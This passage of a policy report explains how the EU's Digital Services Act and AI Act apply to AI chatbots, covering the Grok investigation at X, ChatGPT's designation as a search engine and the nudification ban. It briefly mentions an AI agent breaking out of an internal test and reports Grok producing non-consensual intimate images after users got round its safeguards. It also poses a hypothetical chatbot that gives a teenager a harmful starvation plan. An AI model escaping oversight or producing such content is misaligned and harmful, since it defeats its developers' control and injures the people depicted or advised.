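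X and Musk have also brought two cases asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join both cases in support of X and Musk, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The government has to show the court that it has an interest in the result. The department said these were the first challenges to a DSA enforcement action to reach the General Court.

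The US objections are mainly about who the Commission can hold responsible. In setting the fine, the Commission referred to the turnover of X Holdings or of the whole economic unit that Musk ultimately controls. The Department of Justice argues that this ignores the legal separation between a company and its shareholders, and involves American businesses unconnected to X. It also accuses the Commission of exceeding its territorial authority.

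The Commission rejected this the next day. Regnier said that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and that the Commission had a solid case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

A ruling against the Commission could still affect the Grok case, because the 6% ceiling on fines depends on which companies' turnover counts. If X's own group had a turnover of €3 billion and all of Musk's companies together had €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €180 million based on X's group alone and €1.2 billion based on all the companies. The American objection to including unrelated businesses would be weaker for xAI, though, since xAI develops the product under investigation and PPC Land describes it as X's parent company.

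US pressure on the DSA began well before the court application. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the December 2025 fine an attack on all American technology platforms, and the US ambassador to the EU called it excessive. Vergnolle warns that this pressure raises the stakes of the Grok investigation. There is no direct evidence that the pressure has slowed the case, and the Commission has continued to act against American companies. It opened the Grok investigation less than two months after Rubio's criticism, and on 3 December 2026 it published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements.

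### Where the case stood in December 2026

The Grok investigation was still open in early December, more than ten months after it began. The Commission had not announced preliminary findings, interim measures or a settlement with X.

The DSA sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and ten months is not long compared with earlier cases. In its first case against X, the Commission took about seven months to reach preliminary findings and almost two years to impose the fine. The Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements more than two and a half years after opening that case, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

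But the Commission had promised to prioritize the Grok investigation, and had said at the outset that the risks appeared to have already caused serious harm. It could also decide the case in parts, as it did in the first case, when it fined X for three breaches and left open its questions about illegal content and the recommender system. Here, it could decide whether X sent the required report before launching Grok's image functions while it continues to examine whether the safeguards were adequate.

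The January order to preserve documents about Grok also expires at the end of December 2026. The Commission will have to extend the order within weeks if it still needs those documents and no other obligation protects them.

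## How do the two laws now divide the same AI product?

The AI Act applies to a model and to the AI system built on it, while the DSA applies to the online service through which people use them. A chatbot inside a very large platform or search engine therefore comes under both laws. EU lawmakers dealt with the overlap mainly in recital 118 of the AI Act and in Article 75, which the AI Omnibus rewrote in July 2026, but neither requires the Commission to choose one law.

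### Recital 118: a presumption about risk

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede and explain a law's articles. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118*, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to any AI model or system that a company builds into a designated platform or search engine. The company is then presumed to have fulfilled the AI Act's "corresponding obligations" unless "significant systemic risks not covered" by the DSA emerge in the model.

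If a search company uses its own model to write summaries above its results, and has assessed under the DSA whether those summaries could mislead voters, it can argue that it doesn't have to assess the same risk again under the AI Act.

The presumption has limits. It does not cover the AI Act's duties to publish a training-data summary, adopt a copyright policy or protect a model's weights from theft, because the DSA has no equivalent duties. The DSA also deals with risks from a service that people use, so it is poorly suited to an agent that breaks out of a company's internal test. Many companies also sell the same model to other businesses, and the AI Office can learn little from a DSA assessment of a search engine about what the model might do in a hospital's software.

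The wording is weak because the presumption depends on the DSA applying to the model, not on the company having followed the DSA. On a literal reading, xAI could claim the presumption even though X's risk reports left out Grok, as Vergnolle found. The Commission could reply convincingly that courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, and that no article of the AI Act repeats this presumption.

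### Article 75: who supervises the system

The original Article 75 gave the AI Office powers over an AI system only if the same provider had developed both the system and its general-purpose model. The final text of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), goes further. It makes the office "exclusively competent" to enforce the AI Act for two groups of systems:

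- those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, or from another company in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group);
- those "that constitute or that are integrated into a very large online platform" or search engine.

The exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, some financial systems and the courts apply only to the first group. For the second group, it does not matter who made the model. If a start-up builds a shopping assistant on another company's model and a very large marketplace adds it to its site, the AI Office supervises the start-up. If only small shops used the assistant, a national authority would supervise the start-up instead.

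ChatGPT and Grok on X appear to qualify on both grounds, but a bank's customer-service chatbot built on an OpenAI model would normally qualify on neither. National authorities also remain responsible for businesses that only use a system, unless those businesses belong to the provider's group. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to act, and the office must reply within four months.

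For a general chatbot, the AI Act's current duties on the system are fairly light. The provider must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, mark generated content in a machine-readable form, and avoid the Act's banned practices.

The office also follows different procedures for systems than for models. For systems, it can send a company either a simple request, which must state that answering is voluntary, or a binding decision. The rules on models don't make this distinction. Daily penalties can reach 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. The office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches and name the company, so outsiders should learn the outcome of any case that ends in such a decision.

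### Separate files inside one institution

According to the European Parliament and Council, the Commission's DSA staff can ask the AI Office for its opinion when they review a very large service's risk assessment. For example, they can ask whether an AI system breaks one of the AI Act's bans.

But the two teams cannot freely share evidence. Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, the authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A binding article also requires that information the AI Office collects through its powers over AI systems be used only for AI Act purposes.

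This could cause duplication in a case like Grok's. The Commission can already demand X's internal documents for its DSA investigation. To use the same documents in an AI Act case, the AI Office would need X's consent or would have to request them itself. The rule is inconvenient for the Commission, but it means that a company answering a request knows which law it is defending itself under.

Authorities can also fine a provider under both laws. They must respect the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same offence, and take account of any final fine on the same provider for the same conduct. This limits the total but does not prevent separate fines for separate breaches.

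### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be classified this way (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU over the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. That is about three and a half times the DSA's threshold of 45 million. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) gives the previous figure, disclosed in October 2025, as 120.4 million.

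There was little dispute about the number of users, but it was less clear whether a chatbot is a search engine, since it writes an answer instead of listing other people's pages. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". Verfassungsblog argued for a functional reading, which looks at what the service does for its users. Somebody who asks ChatGPT which pharmacies are open on Sunday wants much the same thing as somebody who types the question into Google.

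Recital 119 of the AI Act already supported this reading. It gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results with its existing knowledge into a single answer. The European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web.

In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been integrated into a social network, as Grok is.

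### When ChatGPT's new duties begin

The additional duties begin in January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the companies four months, and dates the deadline "by January 2027". *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) also gives four months, which would run to the end of December, but puts the deadline at the end of November 2026. The exact day depends on when the Commission notified OpenAI, because the four months run from notification under the DSA (text in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*).

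In early December 2026, OpenAI therefore did not yet owe the Commission a DSA risk assessment of ChatGPT, though it did have some lighter duties. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the Commission and OpenAI had both treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024.

From January, OpenAI will have to carry out the usual DSA risk assessments and audits, give researchers access to data, and publish a database of advertisements. The risk assessments will also have to cover its advertising system. OpenAI had announced weeks before the designation that it would let advertisers place ads in ChatGPT across Europe.

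### Does ordinary chat count as a "related system"?

The 159.1 million figure covers only people who used ChatGPT to search the web. Many conversations involve no search, such as when somebody asks for help with a poem or talks about a divorce. It is unclear whether OpenAI must also assess the risks of those conversations.

The division depends partly on Article 34 of the DSA, which requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a related system. Chat and search share an interface, and users may not notice whether an answer came from the web. If chat did not count, OpenAI could also reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often, even if that made its answers less reliable.

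Snapchat offers a precedent for a narrower reading. The Commission designated its social network but not its messaging service, although both are in the same app. OpenAI could argue that ordinary chat is likewise a separate function. It could also argue that the DSA regulates intermediaries, which connect people with content from others, while a chatbot that answers without searching produces the content itself. This second argument is weaker because a related system does not have to be an intermediary, and the DSA expressly includes algorithmic systems among related systems.

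Even on the narrower reading, OpenAI would have to examine much of the model. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that a model's design and training affect what information it gives people and how it selects, ranks and cites sources. A model's tendency to agree with whatever a user believes, for example, will also affect its search answers.

The main gap would be harm that occurs only in conversations without a search. For example, a teenager might spend months confiding in a chatbot that encourages them to withdraw from their friends. The DSA covers risks to minors and to mental well-being, but a risk assessment limited to search could miss this one.

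The Commission could clarify the matter in its decision on Grok. Vergnolle wants the Commission to clearly define what counts as a related system, so that platforms cannot leave out integrated services as they please. That decision would not settle every question about ChatGPT, because Grok also answers publicly on X, while most ChatGPT conversations are private.

### The ban on nudification systems

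The AI Act's ban on nudification has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. It covers AI systems that generate or alter:

- realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent;
- child sexual abuse material, as defined in an EU directive from 2011.

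A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and correct misuse. A general image generator is therefore not illegal just because someone once bypassed its safeguards to produce a nude picture. The provider needs state-of-the-art safeguards, such as filters and refusal training, and must respond when people get around them.

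Businesses and other organisations that use an AI system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of producing the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use, so the ban does not cover a student at home who uses AI to turn a classmate's photo into a nude image, though criminal law may.

The ban on intimate images of adults is narrower than the word "nudification" suggests. It excludes cartoonish depictions, and realistic images of partly undressed people that show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It also excludes edits to an existing intimate image, such as changing the background, that do not make it more revealing or explicit.

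*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a banned practice as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This maximum probably also applies to companies that the AI Office supervises, although they might argue for 3% because the Omnibus applies that lower ceiling to infringements of "any applicable provision" of the Act. The same legal article also refers to the paragraph that sets the 7% ceiling for banned practices, and that reference would serve little purpose if the 3% ceiling covered those practices too.

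### Who enforces the ban, and would it have reached Grok?

Under Article 75, the AI Office enforces the ban against systems like Grok on X, while national authorities enforce it against small undressing apps built on somebody else's model.

In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium expected its telecoms regulator to take on the role, but its parliament had not yet set a date to vote on the necessary law. In June, another national regulator had said that the division of work with the AI Office was not yet fully defined, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. The final text settles the legal division, but the missing authorities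 leave a serious gap for small apps, which the DSA's strictest rules do not cover.

The ban cannot apply to the images that Grok produced in late 2025 and early 2026, because it did not exist then. It would probably cover many of them if Grok produced them today. Users got the images with simple text prompts, so the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible, even though xAI could say that it never intended Grok to produce illegal images. The dispute would be about safeguards. X's paywall would be a weak defence, and its repeated changes to its filters would be a better one if they worked.

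Images of adults in underwear or bikinis would mostly fall outside the ban, however humiliating they were. The ban would also barely cover how X spread the images after Grok made them. The Commission would still need the DSA for both.

### The two laws compared

The AI Act needs two columns in this comparison because its rules for models and systems differ.

| | AI Act: model | AI Act: system | DSA |
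|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The general-purpose model | The product built on a model, such as a chatbot | The online service, its design and its use |
| Trigger for the strictest duties | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | A banned or high-risk use | Designation, based on 45 million monthly EU users |
| Main duty | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Avoid banned practices; tell users about AI | Assess and reduce the service's risks; undergo audits |
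| Investigator | AI Office | AI Office or a national authority | The Commission's DSA staff |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned practices | 6% of turnover |
| Outside researchers' access | No general right | No general right | Vetted researchers can request internal data; others can use public data |

Outside researchers gain most from the DSA. Vetted researchers can request data to study the service's risks or to check whether the company's safeguards are adequate. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. ChatGPT's designation will allow similar studies of OpenAI. Researchers who are not vetted, including those at non-profits, have a right only to data publicly accessible on the service's interface,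 which may be of limited use when most conversations are private.

### One harmful answer under both laws

Suppose that in February 2027 a 16-year-old asks a chatbot how to lose weight quickly. The chatbot searches the web, finds a forum that promotes starvation and turns the forum's advice into a two-week plan. The teenager follows the plan and ends up in hospital. The chatbot is a designated search engine, and its provider also makes the underlying model, which came out in 2026 and has systemic risk.

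The Commission would probably start with the DSA. A single dangerous answer does not prove a breach, so the Commission would ask whether the company had considered that minors might seek health advice and what it had done about the risk. For example, the company might have ranked medical sources above forums or tested the chatbot with questions about eating disorders. If the company had found the problem in a test and released the product unchanged, the Commission would have a strong case. Vetted researchers could also request data on how often the chatbot gave similar answers.

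Under the AI Act's rules for systems, the company would have to show that the teenager knew they were talking to an AI. The bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities would be harder to apply, because bad advice alone does not prove that the system manipulated or exploited anyone.

The rules for models add a duty to report. If the teenager suffered serious harm to their health and the model was reasonably likely to have caused it, a company that follows the code of practice would have to send the AI Office an initial report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. Recital 118 would not remove this duty, since a DSA risk assessment does not replace an incident report. The recital could help the company if the AI Office asked why it had not assessed the same risk under the AI Act, because the DSA already covers minors and physical well-being.

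The DSA staff could not use the incident report without the company's agreement, but they could send the company their own questions about the case.

If the chatbot had given the same plan without searching the web, the harm to the teenager would have been the same, and the AI Act analysis would barely change. But the DSA case would be much less certain, because the company could argue that ordinary chat was outside the designated service.

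If the user had instead obtained instructions for making a nerve agent, the AI Act would matter more. The DSA covers public security, so the company could still invoke the presumption. But the danger would come from information in the model, which other companies' products might also make available, and an assessment of one search engine would not cover those products.

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million under the DSA and €300 million under the AI Act's rules for models. If the Commission had already fined the company under the DSA for failing to protect minors, it would have to take that fine into account before fining the company again for the same failure. Hiding the incident from the AI Office would be a separate breach.
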